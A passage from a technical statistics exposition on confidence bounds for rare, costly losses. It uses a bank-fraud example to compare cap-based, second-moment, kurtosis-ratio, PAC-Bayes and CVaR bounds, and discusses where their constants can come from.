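If the analyst knows that the loss lies between 0 and C, then A cannot exceed C, and the argument gives a lower bound instead of an impossibility result.

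The floor comes from the same kind of loss that showed the second-moment bound to be nearly the best possible. Suppose the loss equals C with probability q and is zero otherwise. All n observations are zero with probability δ when q = 1 − δ^(1/n), or approximately ln(1/δ)/n. For any slightly smaller q that probability exceeds δ, so a method that reports less than qC on such a sample fails too often. So on an all-zero sample, no method valid for every loss in [0,C] can report less than about

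C·ln(1/δ)/n.

At 95% confidence the floor is 3C/n, where C is the cap and n is the number of payments. With 1,000 payments, the floor is $1.50 for a cap of $500 and $15 for a cap of $5,000. To lower it to $1, the bank needs about three payments for every dollar of the cap.

The floor applies even when the sample contains only ordinary losses. If a loss of C is mixed into any distribution F with probability ln(1/(2δ))/n, the chance that a sample contains none of these added losses is about 2δ. A valid bound must therefore reach the new mean on at least half of the samples from F. At 95% confidence, the new mean is about 2.3C/n above F's mean, if F's mean is small compared with C.

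The floor can't be raised for the all-zero sample. The mean of a loss in [0,C] is at most C times the probability that the loss is positive, so a rule with risk R produces n zeros with probability at most (1 − R/C)^n. This probability is below δ whenever R exceeds C(1 − δ^(1/n)), so reporting C(1 − δ^(1/n)) is valid. For one rule with zero observed losses, the Catoni-type bound used for clipped losses approaches C·ln(1/δ)/n when b is large, which is close to the floor when n is much larger than ln(1/δ).

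### Why the sample cannot supply its own constant

Using the average squared loss on the sample as M can make the bound fail. Take again the rule that loses $5,000 on one payment in 100,000 and nothing on the others. In 99% of samples of 1,000, no loss appears, so the estimate of M, the empirical risk and the gap are all zero. The bank would then report an upper limit of $0 on a risk of 5 cents. The limit would be wrong 99% of the time, though it is supposed to hold with 95% confidence. Doubling the estimate would not help, because it would still be zero.

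The second moment is itself the mean of an unbounded nonnegative quantity, ℓ², so the same theorem applies to an upper confidence limit on it. Such a limit requires a bound on the mean of ℓ⁴, which in turn requires a bound on a higher moment, and so on. The one-sided results for nonnegative losses also require a moment bound. Eshima and colleagues obtain exponential confidence even when the variance is infinite, but they still assume a bound on the p-th moment.

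Data can set a lower limit on a moment, though, and so can refute an assumed M. By Markov's inequality, the chance that at least one of n losses reaches s is at most nM/s². If the bank has assumed M = 400 squared dollars, the chance of a loss of $2,828 or more among 1,000 payments is at most 5%. The bank would have good reason to drop the assumption if it saw such a loss, but seeing none is only weak support, because the $50,000 loss above would usually be missing from the sample too.

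Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud (2026), in *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data*, measure how much of the variance a sample can reveal. Let ξ be the loss after subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation σ. They define α as the largest γ for which

E[ ξ²·1{ξ² ≤ nγ/ln(1/δ)} ] ≥ γ.

Roughly, α is the share of the variance that comes from outcomes common enough to appear in the sample, and nα is an effective sample size. An analyst who knows a lower bound on α can construct a two-sided interval of length proportional to σ√(ln(1/δ)/(nα)) without knowing σ.

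Suppose the loss is C with probability p and zero otherwise. Then α is 1 when p is above about ln(1/δ)/n, and drops to p when p is below that threshold. With 1,000 payments, the effective sample size stays at 1,000 if the loss has probability 1%, but falls to 0.01 if it has probability 1 in 100,000.

Hammouda and colleagues prove that α cannot be learned from the data. An interval that is valid for all distributions with α at or above some level must be as long as that level requires, even when the actual distribution is much easier. *Adaptive confidence intervals with missing data* (2026) has a similar result for samples with missing values. If an interval is valid for every distribution up to a given variance, the part of its length due to the missing values cannot shrink when the data happen to be sub-Gaussian.

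In simulations, Hammouda and colleagues set their method's lower limit on α to 0.25 and drew data with α of 1, 0.25 and 0.1. When α was 0.1, both the Student-t interval and an earlier robust interval missed the mean more often than they should, while the new interval did not. This result is encouraging, but the theory does not guarantee it when α is below the assumed limit.

A published bound that uses M holds with probability 1−δ if the second moment is at most M. If M was justified without using the sample, the reader can check that justification and then rely on the stated confidence level. When the analyst has fitted M to the same sample, the result may still be a reasonable estimate, as with the constant K that Zhang and colleagues simulated for neural networks, but the confidence level has no support.

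### Assuming a ratio of moments

There is a partial way out. Write m for the second moment, and suppose the analyst can assume

E[ℓ⁴] ≤ κm²

for a known κ, without knowing m. The data can then bound m. Since ℓ² is nonnegative with second moment at most κm², the one-sided inequality applies to it. With probability at least 1−δ′, the observed average squared loss m̂ satisfies m ≤ m̂ + m√(2κ ln(1/δ′)/n). Solving for m gives

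m ≤ m̂ / ( 1 − √(2κ ln(1/δ′)/n) ),

as long as n exceeds 2κ ln(1/δ′). For L rules, ln(L/δ′) replaces ln(1/δ′), and κ has to cover all of them.

The assumption doesn't limit the size of the loss, but it can rule out rare costs. For a cost C with probability p and zero otherwise, the ratio is C⁴p/(C²p)² = 1/p, whatever C is, so assuming κ excludes any such cost with probability below 1/κ. The table shows the effect for the bank's four rules, with n = 1,000, an observed average squared loss of 400 squared dollars for each rule, and half of δ = 0.05 used to bound m. The gaps are for the best λ.

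| κ | Rarest cost allowed, if all other losses are zero | Limit on m, as a multiple of m̂ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 3 | 1.21 | $2.07 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 1.47 | $2.27 |
| 50 | 1 in 50 | 3.48 | $3.50 |
| 90 | 1 in 90 | 22.6 | $8.93 |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | none | none |

Here the method gives a bound only if the sample is large enough to contain, on average, about ten occurrences of a loss with probability 1/κ. Under the ratio condition, we therefore measure the losses that appear in the data and rule out the rest by assumption.

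Rarer costs are still possible if ordinary losses contribute enough to the second moment. If a cost with probability p accounts for a share w of the second moment, the ratio is at least w²/p, so w can be at most √(κp). With κ = 50, a $5,000 loss on one payment in 100,000 can supply at most 2.2% of the second moment, so the bank's root-mean-square loss would have to be at least $106.

*Guaranteed Conservative Fixed Width Confidence Intervals Via Monte Carlo Sampling* (Hickernell, Jiang and colleagues, 2012) presents a method based on a ratio of this kind, the kurtosis, which uses deviations from the mean. The method uses one sample to bound the variance and a second, independent one to estimate the mean. For 99% overall confidence and a standard deviation inflated by 10%, the first sample needs 6,593 observations for κ = 2, 59,311 for κ = 10 and 652,417 for κ = 100. The proof uses a Chebyshev-type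 inequality. With the one-sided inequality above, which is enough for an upper limit on a nonnegative loss, about 700, 3,500 and 35,000 observations achieve the same inflation of the second moment.

Hickernell and colleagues argue that a limit on kurtosis is easier to defend than a limit on the variance. Kurtosis doesn't change with the units, and setting its limit 10 or 100 times too high often adds little to the total number of samples, whereas the required sample grows in proportion to an assumed variance. The argument is persuasive for numerical integration, their main application, where the analyst can inspect the function and simulate as many values as the budget allows. For monetary losses, the uncentred ratio E[ℓ^4]/(E[ℓ^2])^2 is hard to guess. It is 6 for an exponential loss. For a log-normal loss, it is about 55 if the logarithm has a standard deviation of 1 and about 8,100 if the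 standard deviation is 1.5. It is infinite for a Pareto loss with P(ℓ > x) proportional to x^(−3).

### Adapting to unknown moments

Some robust estimators of the mean achieve nearly Gaussian accuracy even when the variance is unknown, which seems at first to contradict all this. The standard example is the median of means, which splits the sample into about ln(1/δ) blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. Devroye, Lerasle and colleagues (2015) show in *Sub-Gaussian mean estimators* that its error is at most a constant times σ√((1 + ln(1/δ))/n), with probability at least 1−δ, for every distribution with finite variance σ².

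There is no contradiction, because the error depends on σ. The estimate is good, but an analyst who doesn't know σ can't tell how good. On the all-zero sample, the median of means is zero, as is the ordinary average.

The median of means needs δ in advance. Devroye and colleagues find that a single estimator can work at many confidence levels if the analyst knows the variance to within a constant factor, but not if the variance is completely unknown. A limit on kurtosis can replace knowledge of the variance, and so can approximate symmetry, meaning that averages of k or more observations fall on each side of the mean with probability at least 1/3. For the $5,000 loss on one payment in 100,000, this symmetry condition holds only for k above about 200,000.

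In the multi-armed bandit problem, not knowing the moments can increase regret, the total reward lost over T rounds by not always choosing the best action. With a known limit on the second moment, worst-case regret grows like √T. Genalti and Metelli (2026) prove in *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits* that without a known limit, a player who wants the same growth rate on easy and hard problems can do no better than T^(2/3), and they give an algorithm that achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. Over a million rounds, that is roughly ten times the regret.

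More generally, if regret grows like T^d in the worst case and T^c on a fixed problem, then c + 2d must be at least 2. Requiring d = 1/2 forces c up to 1, so the algorithm learns almost nothing useful even on easy problems. This is again because an action that has given small rewards so far may have a rare, enormous reward that has not yet appeared, and ruling this out takes many trials. When the order of the finite moment is also unknown, regret per round still goes to zero on each problem, but no algorithm guarantees this uniformly across problems.

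These guarantees are possible because they scale with the unknown moment. An algorithm can run without computing the bound's numerical value, but a risk certificate has to include it.

Do and Nguyen (2026), in *Visible Tails*, a paper from November 2026, ask which extra assumption would restore the faster rates. Leave out any set of outcomes with total probability p, up to a level q. Let b be the amount that the omitted outcomes add to the mean, measured from the mean, and let v be the variance of the remaining outcomes multiplied by 1−p. The distribution is visible if

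b ≤ a√(pv)

for every such set. After about 1/p observations, the omitted outcomes have typically not occurred, and √(pv) is about the standard error of the average. Visibility therefore requires that the hidden part of the mean be no more than a multiple of the error that the analyst already allows for.

Given a and q, the algorithm discards the most extreme observations and adds a margin based on the spread of the rest, multiplied by 3(1+a). This gives an upper confidence limit on the mean and achieves the rates for known moments, up to constants. Conversely, any strategy that explores within a fixed budget has regret that grows like a power of T on each distribution that violates a corresponding condition, so visibility is close to the weakest assumption that works. Visibility covers all symmetric distributions with a finite mean, and Pareto distributions whose tail exponent stays away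 from 1.

For the bank, losing $5,000 on one payment in 100,000 adds 5 cents to the mean loss. With a = 1, visibility requires the other losses to have a standard deviation of at least about $16. If the other losses are all zero, no value of a is large enough. Having to learn a and q along the way also weakens the guarantee. Do and Nguyen show that it does so by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes but can't stay bounded.

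### Where a constant can come from

Contracts and physical limits are the most direct sources of a cap. If the bank's system refuses payments above $500, then C = $500 follows from how the system works. The cap fails if the loss also includes costs such as a dispute fee or an investigation, or if a software fault lets a larger payment through. An insurance policy that pays everything above $10,000 also sets a cap, but exclusions can remove it, and an insurer is most likely to default when many large claims arrive together.

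A correct physical limit on the loss can still be too large to give a useful bound. Hammouda and colleagues mention satellite positioning, where a lost connection can cause rare, large errors. The error can't exceed about 12,750 km, the greatest straight-line distance between two points on the Earth's surface. With 1,000 readings at 95% confidence, a bound based on that limit can't be lower than 38 km.

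Sometimes the constant can be calculated from the formula for the loss. Smoothing a language model's predictions caps its log loss at a computable value. When a bank evaluates a new system on an old system's randomised decisions, the weights depend only on the two systems' choice probabilities, so the bank can calculate their second moment. The calculation fails if the recorded probabilities are wrong. If the recorded probability of a choice is 1% but the old system actually made it 0.1% of the time, the correct weight is ten times the computed one. Even a correct cap on log loss doesn't limit the damage that a bad prediction causes.

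A separate, larger dataset can be useful even if it doesn't record what the bank's rules would have done. Suppose an industry body holds the amounts of 10 million card payments. If no rule can lose more than the amount of the payment, the second moment of the amounts serves as M for all rules at once. At 99% confidence, even a ratio of κ = 10,000 inflates the estimate by only 11%, so a ratio assumption is still needed, but a much weaker one is enough. The main danger is that the dataset describes a different population, such as other customers or a time before a new kind of fraud. Records can also leave out the cases that matter, for instance if banks that collapsed after a huge fraud stopped reporting.

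Engineering analysis can cover events that no dataset contains. An engineer lists the ways a system can fail, bounds the probability p_j and cost C_j of each, and adds up p_j·C_j² to bound their contribution to the second moment. Suppose a stolen signing key could cost a bank $2 million on a single transfer, and the analysis puts the probability at no more than one in 10 billion transfers. That contributes 400 squared dollars, which equals the contribution of all the ordinary losses if their √M is $20. The bound can be too low if the list omits a failure, or if the analysis treats components as independent when they fail together. If the key theft is 100 times more likely than the engineer thought, it contributes 40,000 squared dollars. The correct M is then 40,400 instead of 800, which makes the gap about seven times as wide.

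Even a constant from a good source can lose its independence if the analyst picks among several after seeing the results. Suppose the bank gets estimates of M from three consultants, computes a bound from each and reports the lowest. If n, D and the data are the same, the lowest bound comes from the smallest M, so the bank has in effect assumed that the most optimistic consultant was right.

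## Which bounds stay informative when rare outcomes cost a great deal

Suppose the bank counts its losses in units of $20. An ordinary mistake costs at most 1 unit. A severe fraud costs C = 1,000 units ($20,000) and occurs in one payment in 100,000 whichever rule the bank uses, so severe frauds add 0.01 to the risk of every rule. The bank has n = 100,000 past payments and a posterior with a KL divergence of 20, which gives D = 23 at 95% confidence. It earns $2 per payment, or 0.1 units, so an upper limit on risk shows that the rules make money only if it is below 0.1.

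The table compares the gaps at the best parameters for each bound. Ordinary losses are zero here, to isolate the severe ones.

| Bound | What the bank must know | Gap | Payments for a gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | Variance of the loss | at least 985 | at least 9.7 trillion |
| Range | C | 10.7 | 1.15 billion |
| Sub-Gaussian, best two-sided proxy | C and the probability | 4.5 | 200 million |
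| Cap-only fast rate, no severe fraud in the sample | C | 0.23 | 230,000 |
| Sub-gamma, both tails | C and the variance | 0.14 | 163,000 |
| Second moment | M = 10 | 0.07 | 46,000 |
| Truncation with a tail term, no losses in the sample | M = 10 | 0.05 | 23,000 |
| Floor for any cap-only method, one rule chosen in advance | C | 0.03 | 30,000 |

Among the PAC-Bayes bounds, only the two that assume M give a value below 0.1. The chi-squared gap is very large because 1 + χ² is at least e^KL, which is about 485 million here. The sub-gamma row uses the constants from Bernstein's inequality, s² = 10 and c = C/3.

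The fast-rate bound is the Catoni-type bound from the section on truncation, with the cap C as the threshold. If the sample contains no severe frauds, the bound limits their frequency to about D/n, or 23 in 100,000, and multiplying by C gives a gap of 0.23. This figure requires a large λ, fixed in advance. The version by Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, which holds for every λ at once, adds as much as 6.1 to D at this sample size, which can raise the gap to 0.29.

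The difference between 0.23 and the floor of 0.03 comes from the KL divergence. The bank can avoid that term by choosing a rule on half of its data and testing it on the other half. If the 50,000 test payments include no severe fraud, which happens 61% of the time, the cap alone gives an upper limit of 0.06. One severe fraud in the test half raises the limit to about 0.115. In this example, a plain test set can give a tighter limit than the cap-only PAC-Bayes bound with half as many payments.

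### The sub-Gaussian proxy of a rare loss

For a loss that equals C with probability p and is zero otherwise, the smallest variance proxy that works in both tails is

σ² = C²(1 − 2p) / ( 2 ln((1 − p)/p) ).

*On the sub-Gaussianity of the Beta and Dirichlet distributions* (2017) derives this formula and traces it to Michael Kearns and Lawrence Saul (1998). In the bank's case, σ² is about 43,400, while the variance is 10. *On strict sub-Gaussianity, optimal proxy variance and symmetry for bounded random variables* (2019) shows that σ² equals the variance only when p = 1/2. According to *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012), the Kearns–Saul inequality improves on Hoeffding's except when p = 1/2.

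The improvement is modest for rare losses, because p enters the formula only through a logarithm. The Kearns–Saul proxy lowers the bank's gap from 10.7 to 4.5. If severe frauds became 100,000 times rarer, the gap would fall only to 3.2, even though those frauds would contribute one ten-millionth of a unit to the risk.

The proxy is so large because of one value of t in the exponential moment E[exp(t(ℓ − R))], namely t = 2 ln((1 − p)/p)/C, or about 23/C here. *Convex-Order Comparison under Bernstein Moment Bounds* (2026) calls this value the Kearns–Saul frequency. Reweighting the outcomes by exp(tℓ) at this t swaps their probabilities, so the severe fraud becomes almost certain.

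An upper bound on risk needs only the lower tail, where the reweighting factor exp(−tℓ) makes the severe fraud even less likely. For p below 1/2, a lower probability means a lower variance, so the second derivative of the cumulant function never exceeds the original variance, C²p(1 − p). The one-sided proxy is therefore just under 10, and the gap falls from 4.5 to 0.07.

Even a two-sided condition can give a much smaller gap if it only has to hold for the values of t that the bank might use. *Convex-Order Comparison under Bernstein Moment Bounds* proves that when the allowed range of t ends before the Kearns–Saul frequency, the endpoint determines the proxy. If the range ends at t = 3.3/C, the proxy is about 42 and the gap is 0.14, the same as for the sub-gamma bound.

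### How the required sample grows with the cost

To reach a gap g, the bank needs

- C²D/(2g²) payments with the range bound,
- CD/g with the fast-rate bound, if the sample contains no severe fraud,
- 2MD/g² with the second-moment bound.

If the severe cost doubles, the range bound needs four times as many payments and the fast-rate bound twice as many. The effect on the second-moment bound depends on M. If severe frauds stay just as likely, M quadruples and the requirement rises from 46,000 payments to 184,000. If they also become a quarter as likely, M and the requirement stay the same.

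The sample size of 230,000 for the fast-rate bound is optimistic. A sample that large contains 2.3 severe frauds on average, and only one in ten contains none. At the average count, the upper limit is about 0.14, even with the best λ.

The second-moment bound needs fewer payments than the fast-rate bound only if M/C is below g/2. As the next calculation shows, M/C is also an upper limit on what severe frauds can contribute. Knowing M is therefore more useful than knowing C only when the second-moment assumption keeps that contribution below half of g, the gap the bank wants to reach.

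### What the assumption proves without any data

A loss of 1,000 adds 1,000² times its probability to the second moment. If M = 10, the probability is at most one in 100,000, and severe frauds contribute at most

M/C = 10/1,000 = 0.01

to the risk. The bank can work this out before it collects any payments. The second-moment bound then uses 100,000 payments to reach a gap of 0.07, almost seven times larger. For severe frauds the argument is circular, because the bank has assumed a stronger limit than the one it proves. The two-sided sub-Gaussian bound has the same problem, since anyone who knows C and p also knows their product.

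At any threshold t, losses of t or more contribute at most M/t to the risk, by the argument already used for truncated losses. That limit comes from the assumption. The data can provide evidence only about the smaller losses, and only up to a certain size. If M = 10, a loss of size s can have a probability of at most 10/s². The sample is likely to reveal it only if that probability is above about D/n, which means that s is below

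√(Mn/D) ≈ 209.

If the bank chose a rule after looking at the data, a loss of 209 with probability 23 in 100,000 could easily be missing from the sample. That loss would add 0.048 to the rule's risk, so most of the gap of 0.07 guards against losses of around 200 units rather than the severe fraud loss of 1,000.

If the bank knows that no loss falls between 1 and 1,000, it can treat ordinary losses and severe frauds separately. Ordinary losses have a range of 1, so the range bound gives them a gap of 0.011. Severe frauds add 0.01, which rests on the assumption rather than on the payment data. The total gap is 0.021, less than a third of the second-moment gap.

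The assumption is also stronger than the sample can support. For a single rule chosen in advance, 100,000 payments without a severe fraud give 95% confidence that the probability of one is at most 3 in 100,000, but M = 10 requires it to be at most 1 in 100,000. If the true probability is 3 in 100,000, severe frauds contribute 0.03, and about one sample in 20 still contains none.

### When only some rules can reach the severe cost

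Now suppose that most of the bank's rules block the payments on which severe frauds occur. The loss of these rules never exceeds K(h) = 1. The remaining rules have K(h) = 1,000, with 1% of the prior probability and 0.01% of the posterior probability. The bounds for hypothesis-dependent ranges then give these gaps:

| Bound | Gap |
|---|---|
| Original HYPE theorem, λ = √n | 1,580 |
| Original HYPE theorem, best λ | 19 |
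| The same, with Hoeffding's constant | 9.6 |
| Posterior average of squares (Haddouche and Guedj) | 0.22 to 0.31 |
| Posterior average of cumulants (Casado and colleagues) | 0.13 |
| Posterior average with Hoeffding's constant | 0.11 |

In the original theorem, the exponent λ²K(h)²/(2n) equals 500,000 when λ = √n and K(h) = 1,000. Giving rules with this K(h) only 1% of the prior lowers the logarithm of the prior average by just ln 100, or about 4.6. Haddouche and colleagues note that a large cap calls for a λ below √n. Here the best λ is 1.9, which makes the term D/λ alone equal to 12.

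In the bound by Haddouche and Guedj, the posterior average of K(h)² is 101. The gap is 0.31 if the observed squared losses are as large as possible and 0.22 if they are zero. The last two rows use smaller constants.

All these gaps are still above 0.1 because the posterior puts 0.01% of its weight on the dangerous rules. In the worst case, those rules lose 1,000 on every payment and add 0.1 to the average risk, which is the bank's entire margin. The bank knows K(h), so it can remove these rules from the posterior. Doing so hardly changes the KL divergence and reduces the gap in the last row from 0.11 to 0.011. The original theorem still gives 19, because the dangerous rules remain in the prior.

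Another option is to cap the recorded loss for every rule. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (2026) considers this for automatic controllers but argues that the cap requires tedious calibration and makes the loss insensitive near its upper end. It instead uses a sub-Gaussian bound whose constant depends on the controller.

### When a severe fraud appears in the sample

In the earlier case where every rule is exposed to severe frauds, a sample of 100,000 payments contains no severe frauds 37% of the time, exactly one 37% of the time, and two or more 26% of the time. The table gives the upper limit on risk, which is the observed average plus the gap. The parameters stay fixed, with λ = 3n/C for the fast-rate bound and the best λ for the others.

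| Bound | No severe fraud | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 10.72 | 10.73 | 10.75 |
| Sub-Gaussian, two-sided proxy | 4.47 | 4.48 | 4.50 |
| Cap-only fast rate | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Haddouche and Guedj | 0.068 | 0.112 | 0.199 |
| Second moment | 0.068 | 0.078 | 0.098 |
| Second moment, losses clipped at 102 | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.071 |

A severe fraud in the sample barely changes the range and sub-Gaussian bounds, but only because they were already so large. It adds 0.01 to Haddouche and Guedj's bound through the average loss and 0.034 through the squared loss, so the bank can no longer conclude that its rules make money. The plain second-moment bound stays below 0.1 with up to three severe frauds. If M = 10 is correct, only about 2% of samples contain four or more, so a fourth would be a good reason to question M.

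With clipping, even three severe frauds raise the limit by only 0.003, because the assumption about M covers the rest. The clipped bound therefore barely responds to evidence that severe frauds are more common than the bank assumed. A bank that uses it should count severe frauds separately and compare the count with M.

### Whether the mean is the right target

The average loss is the same whether a bank loses 1,000 on one payment in 100,000 or 0.01 on every payment. A bank with large reserves might accept either, but a small one could fail after a single severe fraud. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson, 2020) gives examples from medicine and engineering, such as a slightly excessive dose of a dangerous drug or a car that passes another a few centimetres too close. In such cases a method can improve on average while still making disastrous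 mistakes.

They use conditional value at risk (CVaR), a standard measure in finance. For a share α between 0 and 1, CVaR is the average loss over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Formally,

CVaR_α(h) = min over μ of { μ + E[(ℓ(h,z) − μ)₊]/α },

where the best μ is the loss level that separates the worst outcomes from the others. An equivalent definition lets an adversary multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 1/α, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1, and takes the largest expected loss the adversary can produce. At α = 1 this is the ordinary mean.

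A rule that always loses 0.01 has a CVaR of 0.01 at every α. For the rule with severe frauds, CVaR is 1 at α = 0.01, 100 at α = 0.0001, and 1,000 at α = 0.00001 or below. A smaller α makes CVaR weight severe frauds more heavily and depend on fewer observations.

The one-sided second-moment bound leads directly to an upper limit on CVaR. For any μ ≥ 0 fixed in advance, (ℓ − μ)₊ is nonnegative and its second moment is at most M, so with probability at least 1−δ, for every posterior Q at once,

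E_Q[CVaR_α(h)] ≤ μ + (1/α)·( E_Q[ (1/n)Σ(ℓ(h,z_i) − μ)₊ ] + √(2MD/n) ).

The bank can try several values of μ by dividing δ among them. As with the mean, it must know D in advance to choose the best λ.

But M limits CVaR even without data. The adversary's weights lie between 0 and 1/α and average 1, so their average square is at most 1/α, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives CVaR_α ≤ √(M/α). The table compares this limit with the one from a sample that contains no losses, using μ = 0:

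| α | Payments in the worst share | True CVaR | Limit from M alone | Limit from M and the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.68 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 1 | 32 | 6.8 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 68 |
| 0.0001 | 10 | 100 | 316 | 678 |
| 0.00001 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 6,780 |

The two limits are equal when αn = 2D, which is 46 payments here. If the worst share contains fewer payments than that, the bound gives a weaker limit than the one it assumes. Concentrating on the tail makes this circularity worse, because fewer observations are relevant and the bound depends more on the assumption.

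### A PAC-Bayes bound for CVaR

Mhammedi and colleagues prove a bound for losses between 0 and 1. Let Ĉ be the CVaR of the posterior-averaged losses on the sample, N = ⌈log₂(n/α)⌉ and 𝒦 = KL(Q‖P) + ln(N/δ). With probability at least 1−2δ,

E_Q[CVaR_α(h)] ≤ Ĉ + √( 27Ĉ𝒦/(5αn) ) + 2εĈ + 27𝒦/(5αn),

where ε = √(ln(N/δ)/(2αn)) + ln(N/δ)/(3αn). The product αn takes the place of the sample size. If the observed CVaR is small, the square-root term is also small, and the penalty shrinks almost like 1/(αn).

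The proof turns CVaR into an ordinary mean:

1. Multiply each loss by the weight that the adversary would give it. The expected value of the weighted loss is exactly the CVaR.
2. The adversary's weights average 1 over the whole population, but not necessarily over the sample. Show that their sample average is within ε of 1, with high probability. The average weighted loss is then at most Ĉ(1 + ε).
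3. Since no weight exceeds 1/α, the weighted losses are bounded, and a Bernstein-type inequality controls their exponential moment. The usual change of measure and Markov's inequality give a bound for each λ.
4. Apply a union bound over a grid of λ values, which accounts for the N inside the logarithm.

The bank's loss must be divided by C before the theorem applies. With α = 0.01, 95% confidence and no severe fraud in the sample, the resulting limit on CVaR is 145 units, while the true CVaR is 1. A cruder method gives a tighter limit in this example. When losses are nonnegative, CVaR is at most the mean divided by α, so the cap-only limit of 0.23 on the mean gives a limit of 23 on CVaR. The factor of 27/5 accounts for most of the difference between the two CVaR limits.

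Mhammedi and colleagues also give inequalities for a single hypothesis whose unbounded loss is sub-Gaussian or sub-exponential. In the sub-Gaussian case the main term is (σ/α)·√(2 ln(2/δ)/n). Because α is outside the square root, reducing it from 1 to 0.01 multiplies the term by 100. They conjecture that α can go inside the root, as it does for bounded losses, which would reduce that factor to 10. With the Kearns–Saul proxy, the term is about 195 units for a single rule, so this approach is no better for rare severe losses than it was for the mean.

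### CVaR under heavy tails

Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, assume only that a moment of order p, with p between 1 and 2, is at most M_p for every hypothesis. Their results are not PAC-Bayes bounds. They cover finite classes and classes of limited complexity, including some with dependent data, and the error shrinks in proportion to

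(1/α)·M_p^(1/p)·n^(−(p−1)/p),

up to logarithms and the complexity of the class. They also prove that no learning method can improve on this rate in the worst case, once n is at least of order 1/α. The factor 1/α is therefore unavoidable for an analyst who knows only a moment.

Their theorem for a fixed hypothesis limits how far the sample CVaR can rise above the true CVaR, and the limit depends only logarithmically on δ. This limit cannot hold for the ordinary sample CVaR, because one rare loss can raise the sample CVaR too far. For example, if p = 1.5 and the loss is zero except for one large value with probability 0.052/n, slightly more than 5% of samples contain the large value at least once. In those samples, the sample CVaR exceeds the true one by at least 6.8 times the expression above, while the theorem's limit at δ = 0.05 is only 3.1 times that expression. An upper bound on the true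 CVaR instead requires limiting how far the sample CVaR can fall below it, and there the one-sided argument does give logarithmic dependence on δ.

Truncation solves the overestimation problem, and Mulumudi and colleagues analyse a version with the threshold (M_p·n)^(1/p). With the bank's figures and p = 2, the threshold is exactly 1,000, so truncation doesn't reduce the loss from a severe fraud. The guarantee for this version bounds the excess risk, meaning how much worse the chosen rule is than the best available one, but not the CVaR of either rule.

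They also show that minimising the sample CVaR can be unstable. Even if one rule is clearly better than the others, a single observation can change which rule is chosen, and the probability of this falls only polynomially with n.

The bank can run into this problem even though its losses are capped. Suppose it compares the rule with severe frauds, whose CVaR at α = 0.01 is 1, with a rule that always loses 0.5. In the 37% of samples that contain no severe fraud, the first rule has a sample CVaR of zero, so the bank chooses it even though its true CVaR is higher. One severe fraud raises the sample CVaR to 1 and reverses the choice. If the bank compared means instead, the rule with severe frauds would be better, at 0.01 against 0.5, and a single severe fraud wouldn't change the choice.

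### Risk measures over groups

Sometimes the bank knows which payments could involve a severe fraud, such as large international transfers. Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures*, divide the data into groups and let the adversary change the weights of whole groups. Let π be the reference weights and ρ the adversary's weights. The constrained f-entropic risk is the largest average of the group risks under any ρ that satisfies two conditions:

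- No group's weight rises by more than a factor of 1/α.
- An f-divergence between ρ and π is at most β. An f-divergence is any measure of the difference between distributions that averages a convex function f of their ratio. The KL and chi-squared divergences are examples.

If β is very large, only the first condition matters and the measure is CVaR over groups. If α is close to zero, only the second matters.

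For losses between 0 and 1, Atbir and colleagues bound the risk of a single hypothesis drawn from the posterior. With G groups and m_A observations in group A, the gap is

√( E_{A∼π}[ ( ln⁺(Q(h)/P(h)) + ln(2G√m_A/δ) ) / (2αm_A) ] ),

where ln⁺ is the logarithm with negative values set to zero. The gap depends on α but not on f or β. The proof bounds the risk of each group, combines these bounds with a union bound, and uses the limit of 1/α on the weights.

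Suppose large transfers make up 0.1% of the bank's payments and include all the severe frauds. The average loss on a large transfer is then 10 units. At α = 0.01 the adversary can raise the weight of these transfers from 0.1% to 10%, so the risk measure equals 1. For a rule with ln(Q(h)/P(h)) = 20, the formula gives a gap of 169 units. A tighter version, which compares the observed and true risks through a KL divergence, gives 55 if the sample contains no severe fraud. The bank can use its knowledge of the group to decide where to collect more data, but the cap of 1,000 still determines the scale of the bound.

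Atbir and colleagues also consider the case in which every observation is its own group. The gap then has 1/α outside the square root. For the bank at α = 0.01, it is about 1,550 units, which is more than the cap. The theorem bounds the expected value of the sample CVaR rather than the true CVaR, which can be higher. At α = 1/100,000, the bank's sample CVaR is the largest observed loss. The true CVaR is 1,000, but the expected sample CVaR is 632 because 37% of samples contain no severe fraud.

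Their experiments used small neural networks trained on four data sets with unequal class sizes, including one on oil spills in which 4% of the examples belong to the smaller class. They used a bounded form of cross-entropy as the loss and half of the training data to learn the prior. Treating each class as a group gave the smallest bounds for α of 0.3 or less and the best balance between precision and recall. The bounds for single-observation groups were generally lower than those of Mhammedi and colleagues, unlike in the bank's example.

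The bounds became tighter as α increased, but the classifier with the tightest bound was not the best one. An analyst therefore can't choose α by minimising the bound, since that would always favour α = 1, the ordinary mean. The bank would have to set α according to how large a loss it can survive.
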